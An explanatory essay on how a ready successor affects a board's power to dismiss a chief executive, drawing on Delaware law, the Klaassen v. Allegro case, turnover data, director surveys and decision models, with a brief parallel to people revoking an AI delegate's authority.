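# Succession readiness and the power to dismiss a leader

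## Why the power to dismiss may depend on a ready successor

Succession readiness is how soon, and how well, an organisation could fill its top post if the holder left today. In a company, that post is chief executive, and the board of directors, a small group elected by shareholders to oversee the business, decides who holds it. Boards of large American companies dismiss only about 2 or 3 in every hundred chief executives each year. One possible reason is that directors who want a change have no replacement ready. There are two competing explanations, and much of the evidence fits more than one of the three.

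### Holding the power and being able to use it

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company or directs the people who do, and it decides how officers are appointed and removed where the company's bylaws do not. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove directors, but they cannot remove the chief executive directly. *Gorman v. Salamone*, by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, summarises a case in which a Delaware court struck down a bylaw that would have let shareholders remove officers. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (2018), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, discusses a dispute in which the court held that only the board can hire and fire officers. So if the board will not act, the shareholders' remedy is to change the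 board.

Under the statute, a board could remove its chief executive immediately, even with no successor in mind. An officer serves until a successor takes over, or until the officer resigns or is removed, if that happens first. A failure to elect officers does not dissolve the company.

*Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (Laster, 2013), a Delaware Court of Chancery opinion, reconstructs one dismissal almost week by week. Allegro, a private company in Dallas, sells software for energy trading. Its founder, Eldon Klaassen, took $40 million from two investment funds on a forecast of $85 million in revenue for 2010, but actual revenue was under $35 million. By October 2010 the funds' two directors were ready to consider a new chief executive. The two outside directors, both of whom Klaassen had proposed, asked for more time for him, and he got it. In July 2012 one of them, Raymond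 Hood, warned Klaassen that a single outside vote added to the funds' two would be enough to remove him. Klaassen asked the company's lawyer, who said the board could remove him, and an outside firm confirmed it.

By late August all four directors agreed that Klaassen should be dismissed, but "they faced a major hurdle: no clear successor". The funds considered promoting the finance chief or running a full search. They also considered Hood, who had run several companies but at first wanted nothing to do with "this hairball". Hood changed his mind during September, which convinced one of the funds' directors that dismissal was the best course and also influenced the other outside director. The board removed Klaassen on 1 November.

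The lack of a successor explains only a small part of this board's delay. It held the board up for some weeks, after patience and loyalty had held it up for most of two years. Allegro was also lucky to have a professional chief executive already on its board, since otherwise it would have faced a search. And Hood's readiness to take the job was tied to Hood's vote. Klaassen argued in court that the funds had given Hood the job in exchange for the vote, and Hood conceded a conflict of interest.

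### Credible dismissal

A threat of dismissal is credible when the leader has reason to believe that the board would carry it out and could sustain the decision. Suppose that a company would need a year to find a new chief executive, and that losing customers and staff during that year would hurt it more than another year of mediocre results. Sensible directors would then tolerate the results. The chief executive can make the same comparison, and so knows it is safe to ignore the board's warnings. If a successor could start immediately, the chief executive would have a reason to do better before the board voted. Readiness could therefore work without any dismissals, which makes its effect hard to measure.

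A board that votes to dismiss a leader may not be able to make the dismissal last. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within a week. Allegro's directors gave Klaassen no notice because they feared what an angry founder could do with access to the code, the cash and the employees, and they sent two executives to secure the company's main assets before they told him. Even so, within weeks he wrote to ExxonMobil, a major customer, that Allegro had become dysfunctional, and Exxon put the company on a watch list. Seven months after the vote he sued to get his post back, but Laster held that he had waited too long and had acted in the meantime as if he accepted his removal.

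Klaassen's conduct before the vote complicates the theory. He clearly took the threat seriously, since he asked lawyers about it more than once, yet he changed very little. A credible threat gives a leader a reason to improve but not the ability to do so. His management also shows how much a leader can affect whether a successor is ready. An operations chief whom the investors had insisted on left after ten months, unable to work with him. He fired his head of sales four days before the end of a quarter with no replacement lined up, although the directors had asked for one. A chief executive who loses senior staff this way, whether by design or by temperament, leaves the company with few strong deputies and is therefore harder to dismiss.

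### Four kinds of replacement

"Ready" can mean several things, depending on who is to take over.

- An heir apparent is an insider whom most people expect to become the next leader. The board knows this person's work and can hand over the post for good.
- An emergency successor is someone whom the board has named in advance to step in at once if the chief executive leaves without warning. The arrangement covers tomorrow morning and need not cover the next five years.
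- An interim chief executive holds the post while the board looks for a permanent one. An emergency successor who steps in often becomes exactly this, but a board can also pick an interim on the day, with no plan at all.
- An outside hire comes from another organisation, usually after a search, so the board can rarely count on one at short notice.

Directors such as Hood do not fit neatly into any of these categories. They know the company but have not worked in it, and they are often counted as insiders in statistics. O'Kelley and Combe report in *Global CEO Turnover Index* that 4 of the 32 new chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, came from their own companies' boards in the first half of 2026.

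David Larcker, Brian Tayan and Edward Watts studied 1,399 chief executive departures between 2017 and 2021 at companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the 3,000 largest listed companies in the United States. *What Does CEO Turnover Data Tell Us About Succession Planning?*, their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the board named a permanent successor immediately in 67% of cases and an interim in 22%. In another 10%, the outgoing chief executive stayed until the board found a replacement.

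### How often boards dismiss

Companies need not say why a chief executive left, and they rarely use the word "fired". Researchers have to infer which departures were dismissals, and they call these forced turnover. The most widely used method, which Robert Parrino published in 1997, relies on press reports, the length of notice and the chief executive's age. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, used it to count 879 forced exits in 27,708 chief-executive years at large and mid-sized American companies between 1993 and 2010, or 3.2% a year. Departures of every kind ran at 11.7% a year in their main sample. Celentano and Mello (2024), in *Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?*, report 3% for forced exits and 12% for all departures from 1998 to 2018, while Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired* (2011) gives 2% for forced exits in the economist Lucian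 Taylor's data. The rate for all departures has hardly moved since. PwC's *Today's CEOs* (2026) reports that between 10% and 13% of S&P 500 companies appointed a new chief executive in each year from 2016 to 2025.

In 2024, the record year, the firm exechange counted 134 forced exits of chief executives from Russell 3000 companies, which is about 4.5% of roughly 3,000 companies. The much higher figure in its *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), 39.8%, is the share of departing chief executives who were forced out that year. The firm's measure is also looser than the academic one. It gives a departure up to nine points for signs such as short notice, a weak share price or an opaque explanation, and counts a score of eight or more as forced.

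The academic figure, for its part, is probably too low. Parrino's method puts down almost every exit after the age of 60 as a retirement. Yet Jenter and Lewellen show that supposedly voluntary departures run at 6.8% a year among the best-performing twentieth of companies and at 13.7% among the worst. Some of those retirements must owe something to bad results. They therefore drop the distinction and ask how many departures would not have happened had results been good. They take the departure rate among the best performers as the background rate and calculate, for any other group:

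*performance-induced rate = (group's rate − background rate) ÷ (1 − background rate)*

In one version of the estimate, 18.7% of chief executives in the worst-performing tenth of companies leave each year, against 7.7% in the best. Poor performance therefore accounts for a departure rate of about 12% in the worst tenth, slightly more than the 11-point difference because the estimate allows for people who would have left that year anyway. Across all companies, departures due to poor performance average 4.4% a year, or 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for some such departures even among the best performers, gives 6.4%, or 55%. Both estimates include leaders who quit voluntarily, so neither measures dismissals alone.

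Even on these more generous numbers, a chief executive in the worst tenth has more than a four-in-five chance of keeping the job for another year. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Many Companies Aren’t Prepared to Replace Underperforming CEOs* reports that four in ten keep their jobs through five years of worst-in-class return on assets. In 2025, according to The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025), 14% of S&P 500 companies in the bottom quarter for shareholder returns changed their chief executive, only slightly more than the 12% of the rest that did.

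### Three explanations and what each predicts

The readiness explanation is that boards would dismiss leaders more often if they had someone to appoint. According to Spencer Stuart's *When performance declines*, directors inclined to replace a chief executive may stall for lack of ready alternatives. Spencer Stuart is a search firm that makes money by finding such alternatives, but Allegro's directors described the same obstacle under oath. However, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog data, the departures that looked most like dismissals split fairly evenly between permanent and interim successors, so many boards evidently do dismiss without a long-term replacement ready. This refutes the strong claim that unreadiness prevents dismissal, but it doesn't show how many other boards kept a leader because they had no successor. The link between dismissal and unreadiness in these data is also weak evidence,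 because the data use exechange's scores, and "succession issues" is one of the nine signs that raise a score.

If boards hold back because they lack a ready successor, then gaining one should make them more likely to dismiss a poorly performing leader, and to do so sooner, even with the same directors and the same results. It should not make them more likely to dismiss a leader who performs well.

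Another view is that directors have personal reasons to avoid dismissing a leader. Celentano and Mello list discomfort, unpaid effort, the possible loss of their own seats, and a reputation that may keep them off other boards. Esade's *Why boards hesitate to replace struggling CEOs after interim leadership* adds the embarrassment of admitting a bad appointment. Loyalty matters too; the other outside director at Allegro, George Patrich Simpkins, testified to feeling concern for the man who "had brought me on the board". Taylor, in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, estimates that boards act as if a replacement cost shareholders at least $200 million, and attributes most of that to entrenchment, a leader's protection from dismissal for reasons other than value to the company. On this view, a ready successor should change little, because directors who do not want to act will find another reason to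 wait. Dismissals should rise when the directors change, or when outside pressure makes inaction more uncomfortable than dismissal.

Or perhaps boards dismiss rarely because dismissal is rarely the right decision. Poor results can come from bad luck or a declining industry, and a new leader may do no better. PwC's figures give this some support. Companies that appointed today's S&P 500 chief executives had trailed the index's average shareholder return by about 12 percentage points over the two years before the change, and they still trailed by about 5 over the two years after. Some of that recovery would probably have happened anyway, as bad runs end. In technology, media and telecommunications, the gap widened from 10 points to 25. But these figures cover every kind of succession and only chief executives still in post, so they are weak evidence of what a well-judged dismissal achieves.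 If dismissal is seldom warranted, a ready successor should again make little difference to how often boards dismiss, though an exceptionally good candidate might change a few close decisions. Pushing boards to dismiss more often in general would then not make companies perform better, whereas under the unwillingness explanation it would.

The effect of a ready successor on a board's power to dismiss is hard to test for two reasons. First, a credible threat of dismissal may improve a leader's conduct, so readiness could leave the total number of dismissals unchanged or even reduce it. A better measure is turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much more likely a chief executive is to lose the post when results are poor. Second, the decision to dismiss can come before the search for a successor, as it did at Allegro. Anyone comparing companies from outside would have seen a board with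 a replacement ready, followed by a dismissal, and might have concluded that the replacement made the dismissal possible. Similarly, directors who are unwilling to dismiss a chief executive may lack a candidate because they are unwilling, since grooming a successor would strain a relationship they want to protect.

### The same question about an AI delegate

People now face a version of this problem with AI delegates, which are AI systems given continuing authority to decide or act for people, for instance to approve payments or run a company's computer network. People may have every right to withdraw that authority, which is called revocation, and still hesitate because nobody else can do the work any more. The equivalent of a ready successor is standing fallback capacity, meaning people, systems and records that can take over the essential work at short notice. The parallel is imperfect,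 because a board that dismisses a chief executive normally names at least an interim replacement the same day, whereas people can switch an AI off and put nothing in its place. Revocation therefore needs no successor when the work can wait. But when the work is urgent, as with a hospital's drug orders or a power grid, people who can switch the AI off are still in about the same position as Allegro's directors in late August 2012.

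## What boards prepare and how ready directors say they are

A succession plan sets out how a board will choose and prepare the next chief executive. Boards use the phrase for anything from a list of names to years of moving executives between jobs to prepare them. A plan is more useful to a board that wants to dismiss its chief executive if the candidates could take over.

### What goes into a plan

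Directors usually start with a profile of the person they will need, based on where they expect the business to go. According to PwC's *The CEO succession planning practices of top-performing boards* (2026), the profile normally comes with the board's view of how ready the inside and outside candidates are, a rough timetable for a planned handover, and one or more people who can step in immediately.

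Boards' profiles of the next chief executive go out of date quickly. *CEO Succession*, a study by the University of South Carolina's Center for Executive Succession, draws on 44 interviews with directors, investors and consultants, and on a 2024 survey of 49 directors of large listed companies. In the survey, 72% said their boards had analysed the company's future strategy, but only 58% thought the profile of the next chief executive matched that strategy.

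Boards list internal candidates and estimate when each could do the job: now, in a year or two, or in three or four years. In a 2024 Spencer Stuart survey of directors, 58% said their boards had drawn up such plans in the past year. A candidate who needs two more years is little help to a board that wants to replace its leader this month. Heidrick & Struggles (2010), another search firm, urged directors to ask whether everyone in their plan was "always 1-3 years out from being viable".

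Preparing insiders takes longer than most plans allow. In *More and Better Options*, O'Kelley, Fields and McShane (2025) of the search firm Russell Reynolds recommend that boards plan at least five years ahead. The firm asked 440 directors with a formal long-term plan how far ahead it reached. Only 8% said five years, and half said one to three. One board in the South Carolina study found that its strong internal candidate still needed several years in particular jobs. Some companies do little to speed up this preparation. Fourteen percent of Spencer Stuart's respondents chose "none of the above" from a list that included coaching, promotion to broader roles and planned job rotations.

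Boards also review external talent, although less often. About a third of Spencer Stuart's respondents had done so in the past year. *How Do Boards Organize Themselves for CEO Succession Planning?* (Stamoulis, 2025) reports a median of one internal and two external candidates at the final decision, even though about 76% of the chief executives who took office in the first half of 2025 were insiders. Knowing the market lets directors judge whether their own candidate is good enough, even if none of the outsiders could start immediately.

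The last element is upkeep. Directors who spoke to the trade magazine Corporate Board Member for *What CEO Exit Crisis?* (2025) agreed that a board should review its plan at least once a year. One of them, Jennifer Tejada, who runs the software company PagerDuty, also recommended testing the plan against possible changes in strategy. But according to the Center for Executive Succession, boards rarely stress-test an emergency plan or keep it current, even when they have named an emergency successor.

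### Emergency plans and long-term plans

An emergency plan names an emergency successor, often the finance chief, the operations chief or another senior executive, while a long-term plan prepares a permanent one. If nobody inside is suitable, PwC suggests a former chief executive or a serving director, and advises the board to ask beforehand whether that person would be comfortable stepping in, and for how long.

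In 2010, 65% of the companies in Heidrick & Struggles' survey had not asked their internal candidates whether they wanted the top job. One of Spencer Stuart's respondents reported having talented insiders who "don't want the responsibility". Tejada often sees emergency plans in which all the stand-ins have day jobs, and wonders whether they would simply quit those jobs.

Planning for a long-term succession can also prepare a company for an emergency. O'Kelley and colleagues describe a large consumer company that was preparing for a handover six to eight years away when its chief executive fell ill and later died. Two insiders who were already training for the top job ran the company together day to day while the board sped up its choice of a successor. Emergency planning is less likely to produce a long-term successor, because a finance chief who can keep the company steady for a quarter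 may be wrong for the next five years.

Neither plan quite fits a dismissal. Boards write emergency plans with death or illness in mind, when nearly everyone wants the stand-in to do well. A dismissed chief executive may work against the new leadership, as Klaassen did at Allegro. The operations chief on the emergency list may owe that job to the person leaving, or share the blame for the results. But a board that dismisses someone chooses the date, so it can brief the stand-in first. A willing emergency successor is therefore enough for a board to vote. Whether it can sustain the decision depends on how long the search takes and how well the stand-in copes.

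### What the rules require

Rule 303A.09 of the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to adopt and publish corporate governance guidelines that cover several subjects, including management succession. The rule is part of the NYSE's *303A.00 Corporate Governance Standards* (2016), which apply in full, with some exceptions, to companies that list ordinary shares there. In the wording that Spencer Stuart quotes, a company's guidelines should explain how the board chooses a chief executive and judges that person's work, and how it would handle succession in an emergency or when the chief executive retires.

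A company can satisfy the rule with a few sentences of policy. The board does not have to name a successor, tell shareholders whether it has one, or rehearse anything. The rule mentions emergencies and retirements but not dismissals, and it does not apply to private companies such as Allegro.

The other push came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and works through shareholders. The SEC's Rule 14a-8 requires a company to include qualifying shareholder proposals in the voting materials it sends out before a meeting, but allows it to leave out proposals about ordinary business. In the two years before October 2009, several companies asked the SEC's staff whether they could leave out proposals on chief executive succession. The proposals typically requested a detailed written policy, with criteria for the post, development of internal candidates and a formal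 assessment. The staff agreed that companies could leave them out, because hiring and firing employees is ordinary business.

The SEC staff reversed that position in *Staff Legal Bulletin No. 14E (CF)* (2009). They now regarded succession planning as a significant policy issue, and wrote that one of a board's key functions is to ensure that a leadership vacancy does not harm the company. Companies could still exclude a succession proposal that would micro-manage them, as the law firm Gibson Dunn pointed out. The bulletin made it easier for shareholders to ask boards to plan for succession, but it does not require boards to do so. It sets out the staff's view, which the Commission neither approved nor disapproved.

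Even this may soon lapse, because the 2009 bulletin interprets Rule 14a-8, which the SEC has proposed abolishing. Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026) reports that in August 2026 SEC staff stopped answering companies' requests to exclude proposals. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), proposed in September, would leave the matter to state law and companies' own documents. Comments closed on 20 November. McRitchie, who opposes the change, warns in *Lobby Day* (2026) that a final vote could come before the 2027 season of shareholder meetings.

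### How ready directors say they are

The best-known figures date from spring 2010, when Heidrick & Struggles and Stanford's Rock Center for Corporate Governance surveyed more than 140 chief executives and directors, most of them at large and mid-sized listed companies in the United States and Canada. Of those surveyed, 51% could not immediately name a permanent successor, and 39% said they had no viable internal candidate. So some companies apparently had a viable internal candidate but still could not have named a successor that day. Full boards spent about two hours a year on succession.

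According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, respondents thought finding a permanent replacement would take 90 days on average. If they were roughly right, the lack of a successor can explain why a board waits some months to dismiss a chief executive, but it cannot easily explain why so many chief executives survive five years of worst-in-class results. Directors at those companies either never looked for a replacement, which suggests unwillingness, or doubted that anyone they found would do better. However, the 90 days were a guess and may not include the time a newcomer needs to learn the business.

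Later surveys give very different pictures of readiness, partly because they ask about different things.

O'Kelley and colleagues report that in 2025 half of directors said an internal candidate would take over if they had to replace their chief executive tomorrow, up 9 percentage points from 2022. The surveys covered 770 directors in 2025 and 900 in 2022, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Nearly half of the 2025 respondents worked in Europe. Each answered for the board on which they had served longest, so the survey probably over-represents settled boards. The 2025 figure includes insiders who would take over only temporarily, whereas the 2010 question was about a permanent successor, so comparing the two cannot show that boards have become readier. Not all of the other half lacked a replacement. About a quarter of directors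 did not know what their emergency plan would be, and others may have been counting on an outsider or a fellow director, as Allegro's board eventually did.

Answers about emergency planning depend just as much on how the question is worded. In 2024, 71% of respondents to a survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) said that in the past year they had identified an interim chief executive for an emergency. In the same year, 49% of Spencer Stuart's respondents said their boards had "aligned on" an emergency plan in the past 12 months. A board can choose an interim chief executive without agreeing on a plan, and some boards may have settled the matter earlier and not revisited it.

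Directors are most confident when they rate their own preparation in general terms. Corporate Board Member and the consultancy Farient Advisors surveyed nearly 100 directors of American listed companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Of these, 86% were confident that they could absorb the sudden loss of a chief executive or another critical executive without damage to performance or operations. But in Spencer Stuart's survey, 45% of directors were concerned that they would have no insider ready when their current chief executive left. Marcia Avedon, who has sat on boards for 20 years, told Corporate Board Member that companies now have plans and emergency names "on a piece of paper", but that these often don't match reality.

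Directors who work harder at succession may feel less prepared. In the South Carolina survey, 48% of directors on boards that paid succession less attention thought they had ample time to complete their planning, against 26% on boards that focused on it. Perhaps planning shows directors how much remains to be done, or perhaps boards start to focus on succession only when a departure is close. In either case, directors on a well-prepared board can report low confidence.

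The results from 2026 are mostly about how much effort boards put into succession planning. Heidrick & Struggles' *Route to the Top US 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,033 chief executives and directors, 253 of them in the United States. Only 25% said they treated chief executive succession planning as a priority, and a third had no specific measures of whether it was working. Among directors, 46% saw a mismatch between what the company most needed and what its chief executive did best. That is far more than the share who dismiss anyone in a given year, but a director can sensibly want to keep a leader despite seeing a weakness. NACD's *Boards Prioritize Strategic Execution, Technology and People Heading into 2026* (2025) reports that directors ranked succession planning as the board practice most in need of improvement in 2026.

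All of these figures warrant some caution. Spencer Stuart, Heidrick & Struggles and Russell Reynolds all gain when boards look unprepared, and each firm chooses its own questions and headlines. Directors have the opposite interest, because succession planning is their job and few people like to admit neglecting it. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Answers about specific facts, such as whether the board has asked a candidate if they want the post, are more useful.

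### Chief executives who resist planning

A board depends on its chief executive for much of its succession planning. The chief executive picks the senior team, assigns the work in which insiders prove themselves, and largely controls which insiders the directors meet. Rosenthal (2026), in *How to Close the CEO Succession Readiness Gap*, argues that boards have low confidence in internal candidates partly because directors see too little of them. Only 52% of the directors in Russell Reynolds' 2025 survey were acquainted with executives below the chief executive.

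The South Carolina researchers asked directors how eager their chief executive was to take part in planning. Directors who served on more than one board answered for both their most and their least effective board, so 49 people gave 71 answers. In 41 answers, the director agreed that the chief executive was eager. In the other 30, the chief executive was reluctant or somewhere in between. One interviewee compared the task to writing a will, which people know they should do but keep putting off. A consultant said that a determined incumbent can "wipe out any candidate any day."

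Chief executives were eager on 70% of the boards that gave succession priority and on 28% of those that did not. Reluctant leaders may hold planning back, but a serious board may also persuade a reluctant leader, and a director may have rated a board poorly because its chief executive was stalling. The groups are also small. The study's main advice is to give heads of human resources a larger role, and the HR Policy Association, which represents them, helped run the survey.

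In Heidrick & Struggles' October 2024 *CEO and Board Confidence Monitor*, 44% of respondents at companies where an independent director led succession planning said the company treated succession as a top priority, compared with 29% where the chief executive or another executive director led it. The difference may arise because boards that care more about succession are more likely to put an independent director in charge.

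Directors cause some of the delay in succession planning themselves. David Larcker of Stanford compares raising succession with a chief executive to bringing home a bad report card, because it suggests dissatisfaction. When a board avoids the subject, its chief executive becomes harder to dismiss, even if he or she does no more than postpone a meeting.

### Transitions delayed for lack of a candidate

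In Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey, 37% of respondents said they had delayed a chief executive transition because they lacked internal candidates. This is the most direct survey evidence for the readiness explanation, because directors were reporting their own actions and the answer reflects badly on them.

The figure does not show that boards keep leaders they want to dismiss. A transition can be an ordinary retirement, in which a successful chief executive agrees to stay another year while the board finishes preparing an insider. Such a delay may cost shareholders nothing. The figure also concerns *internal* candidates, and a board in a hurry could have hired from outside. Some directors may have chosen to wait because they thought an insider would do the job better.

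The 37% is the share of directors who reported a delay, not the share of transitions that were delayed. Almost 60% of the respondents had been through two or more chief executive selections, so they had more than one chance to experience a delay. If several directors of one company answered, they could all have reported the same one. Boards also delay for other reasons. In the past year alone, 13% had put off or extended a transition because of a difficult business context. Some of those boards may have kept a poor performer even with a successor available, at a time when weak leaders do the most harm.

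The figure could also understate how much unreadiness protects chief executives. Directors can report a delay only if they were already considering a change, and when everyone knows that nobody could take over, a director may never raise the subject. A survey could measure this protection better by asking directors whether they had ever concluded that a chief executive should go but kept that person anyway, for how long, and what finally changed.

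## A model of the dismissal decision with and without a ready successor

Directors who keep a chief executive they would rather replace may be making a sensible choice. Dismissal is worthwhile to them only if what they expect from a successor, less the cost of the changeover and less whatever the dismissal costs them personally, exceeds what they expect from the incumbent:

*dismiss if S − C − P > I*

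I is the company's expected value under the incumbent, S its expected value under a successor, C the cost of changing over, and P the directors' personal cost. Shareholders would leave out P. Readiness lowers C, because a ready successor shortens the vacancy, and raises S, because a board chooses better when it has had time to look. Directors who are unwilling to dismiss have a high P. If dismissal is rarely warranted, I usually exceeds S − C, even when the board is well prepared and P is zero.

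### A worked example

The chief executive of a hypothetical company is worth $90 million a year to it. The board looks five years ahead and counts every year equally, so keeping the incumbent is worth $450 million. The board has not prepared a successor, and it has a 40% chance of finding one worth $110 million a year and a 60% chance of ending up with one worth $80 million. The average is $92 million a year, or $460 million over five years, but the company loses $30 million during the vacancy. Dismissal is therefore worth $430 million, and the board keeps the incumbent even though it expects a replacement to be slightly better on average.

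Preparation raises the chance of the better successor to 60% and cuts the vacancy loss to 10. Dismissal is now worth 480, so the board dismisses the incumbent. But if the directors would also lose friendships, work and reputation that they value at 40, dismissal is worth only 440 to them and they keep the incumbent. The table also includes two boards that have prepared in only one respect.

| Board | Successor over five years | Vacancy loss | Directors' personal cost | Value of dismissing | Decision (keeping is worth 450) |
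|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 460 | 30 | 0 | 430 | Keep |
| Shorter vacancy only | 460 | 10 | 0 | 450 | Indifferent |
| Better choice only | 490 | 30 | 0 | 460 | Dismiss |
| Fully prepared | 490 | 10 | 0 | 480 | Dismiss |
| Fully prepared, reluctant directors | 490 | 10 | 40 | 440 | Keep |

An emergency successor mainly shortens the vacancy. With these numbers, a shorter vacancy alone leaves the board indifferent between keeping and dismissing the leader, and the board favors dismissal only if it can also choose a better permanent successor. A company that suffers more from a vacancy would give the opposite result.

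On the same figures, an unprepared board keeps any chief executive who yields more than 86 a year, while a fully prepared board requires 96. A personal cost to directors of 40 lowers both standards by 8, to 78 and 88. Readiness raises the standard by 10 with or without this cost, so evidence that ready boards dismiss more often would not prove that personal costs are small. A ready successor would make no difference only if the directors' reluctance had no fixed size and they found a new objection each time someone removed the last one.

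Suppose that readiness costs 10 in total. If the board comes to want this incumbent out, dismissal with a ready successor is worth 480, while an unprepared board would keep the incumbent and settle for 450. Readiness then gains the company 30, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the board wanting the incumbent out exceeds one third. If the chief executive dies or quits instead, an unprepared succession is worth only 430. Readiness then gains 50, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a death or resignation exceeds one in five. Directors with a personal cost of 40 would not dismiss this incumbent even with a successor ready, so they see no point in preparing for a dismissal.

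None of this includes the effect on the incumbent's conduct. A chief executive who learns that the standard is now 96, and who can meet it, adds 30 over five years, as much as the dismissal would have gained.

### What a board learns by watching a candidate

The rise from 40% to 60% assumes that directors learn something useful about candidates while they prepare. Geelen and Hajda (2026), in *Succession*, build a mathematical model around this learning. A company employs a chief executive and a designated successor, each of whom has either high or low ability, and the board does not know which. It judges the chief executive by the company's cash flow and the successor by watching that person work. If *s* is the probability that the successor is able, it changes with each piece of news according to

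*ds = φ · s(1 − s) · dB*

where *φ* is the speed of learning and *dB* is the unpredictable part of the news. The term *s(1 − s)* is largest when *s* is one half, so news changes the board's mind most when it is most unsure. The board can promote the successor at a cost, or pay an additional search cost to bring in someone from outside.

In this model, employing a successor gives the board a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to act later, once it knows more. Geelen and Hajda prove that a board that learned nothing by watching the successor would never appoint one in advance, because it could just as well hire an outsider on the day the chief executive left. But that result assumes that outsiders can start at once. If a search takes about 90 days, as the directors and chief executives in the Stanford survey expected, a stand-in has some value even to a board that has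 learned nothing about that person.

Learning also gives a board a reason to wait. In the model, annual cash flow is 1 higher under an able chief executive than under a less able one. When a replacement costs 2.5, a board whose chief executive has just left may keep a weak stand-in until it is surer of its candidate. Geelen and Hajda argue that missing succession plans and slow appointments can therefore be good decisions rather than failures of governance. But they assume that the board always acts in shareholders' interests, so the model shows that a sensible board could behave this way but doesn't show how many unprepared boards are sensible.

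The model's most useful result for judging the evidence is that a board free to choose how closely it watches the successor watches less while the chief executive is doing well, because watching is costly and a change looks unlikely. The companies with the most admired leaders may therefore be the least prepared to lose them. Geelen and Hajda see this pattern in General Electric's difficulties after Jack Welch and in Disney's handover from Bob Iger, who had to return in 2022.

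Boards will therefore often prepare because they expect to replace someone, which makes preparation look more effective than it is. Preparation can also look less effective than it is. In the model, boards that learn faster about successors promote better ones, who then stay longer, so good preparation can reduce dismissals over time.

### Why directors who agree may still keep quiet

In the worked example, the board acts as one person. On a real board, a director who wants to dismiss the chief executive has to guess what the other directors will do. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu (2012) model this situation in *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*.

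The chief executive is either good or bad. Each director privately forms an opinion that is more likely to be right than wrong. The directors then discuss the chief executive and vote, and a majority can dismiss him or her. If the company ends up with a bad chief executive, old or new, each director loses *q*, mainly through the shares he or she owns. Directors who vote to dismiss a chief executive and lose the vote suffer a penalty, *c*, such as not being put forward for another term. Criticising the chief executive in the discussion is also risky. If the chief executive survives the vote, there is a probability *ρ* that he or she finds out who was critical, so the expected penalty for speaking up is *ρc*.

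Without a cost of dissent, directors say what they think, and the vote combines everything they know. With one, they are candid only if

*ρc ÷ q ≤ M × (b − r) ÷ (1 − M)*

The probabilities on the right-hand side are those estimated by a director who has an unfavourable opinion of the chief executive. *M* is the probability that most of the board shares that opinion, *b* the probability that the chief executive really is bad, and *r* the probability that a replacement would be bad. If the ratio on the left is higher than the right-hand side, every director praises the chief executive and votes to keep them, even when most directors privately think the chief executive is bad.

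If five directors are each right 70% of the time, and the incumbent and any replacement each start with an even chance of being good, a director with an unfavourable opinion puts *b* at 70% and *M* at about 75%. The limit is then 0.59, so directors speak up only if the expected harm to them from doing so is less than 59% of the harm a bad chief executive would do them.

In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, the replacement is as likely to be good as the incumbent. If preparation raised the replacement's chance from 50% to 60% without changing the incumbent's, the limit would rise to 0.88. Readiness could therefore make directors more willing to speak, as well as improve what happens after they vote. The later journal version of *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* explicitly relates the decision to the cost and probability of finding a good replacement.

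The model also produces late dismissals even when there is no shortage of successors. A director with private doubts may stay silent when published results are good, because colleagues will probably side with the chief executive. Speaking up is safer when results are bad. When Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu add a second vote, directors who stand to lose a lot by dissenting wait for public evidence of failure, although their own shares lose value in the meantime. This fits boards that act only after a collapse, but it fits less well with the chief executives who last through five years of worst-in-class results, because by then every director knows what the others have seen.

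Private conversations can solve much of the problem on a small board. Allegro's four other directors had all agreed that Klaassen should go two months before they voted. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's results hold only if such conversations are difficult enough, which is more plausible on a board of twelve where some directors owe their seats to the chief executive.

Their cost of dissent falls only on directors who try to dismiss the leader and fail, whereas the cost of 40 in the worked example falls on directors who succeed. Board Agenda describes research that found the second kind of cost too. Involvement in a forced departure raised a director's chance of losing a board seat by 55% over the following year. A ready successor may help directors win the vote, but probably does little to protect them afterwards.

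### Managers who make themselves costly to replace

The incumbent can also influence the comparison with a successor. In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) describe how managers spend a company's money on assets worth more under their own management than under anyone else's.

Suppose that the incumbent invests an amount *x* in a line of business, at a cost of *k* per unit. *B(x)* is the profit this brings per unit of managerial ability, *a* is the incumbent's ability in that business, and *b* is the ability of the best available replacement. The company is worth *a·B(x) − k·x* under the incumbent. Under the replacement it is worth *b·B(x) − k·x*, since nobody can get the money back. The difference is

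*(a − b) · B(x)*

If the incumbent is better at running this business than a replacement would be, each extra unit of investment widens the gap between them, and the incumbent can use that gap to bargain for higher pay or more freedom. At the level of investment that is best for shareholders, one more unit leaves them no better or worse off but still widens the gap, so a manager who owns few shares keeps investing past that level. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the board dismisses the manager only if a replacement would do better by more than a certain amount, which is larger for a more lenient board.

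The investment protects the manager only if it is hard to reverse. Hiring extra workers gives little protection, because a new manager can lay them off, but a specialised plant may sell only at a heavy loss. In Shleifer and Vishny's main example, a chief executive who is good at running railways upgrades the railway with money that shareholders would rather have as dividends. Junior staff can use the same method, for example when a secretary keeps the files in a way that nobody else can follow.

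Unwritten promises work similarly. Employees, suppliers and customers may trust the manager personally and leave when the manager does. Shleifer and Vishny use this to explain why a company's share price can jump when an executive dies suddenly, even though firing the same person would have been a mistake. After a death, the company saves the high salary and keeps many of the relationships that a dismissed executive could have taken elsewhere.

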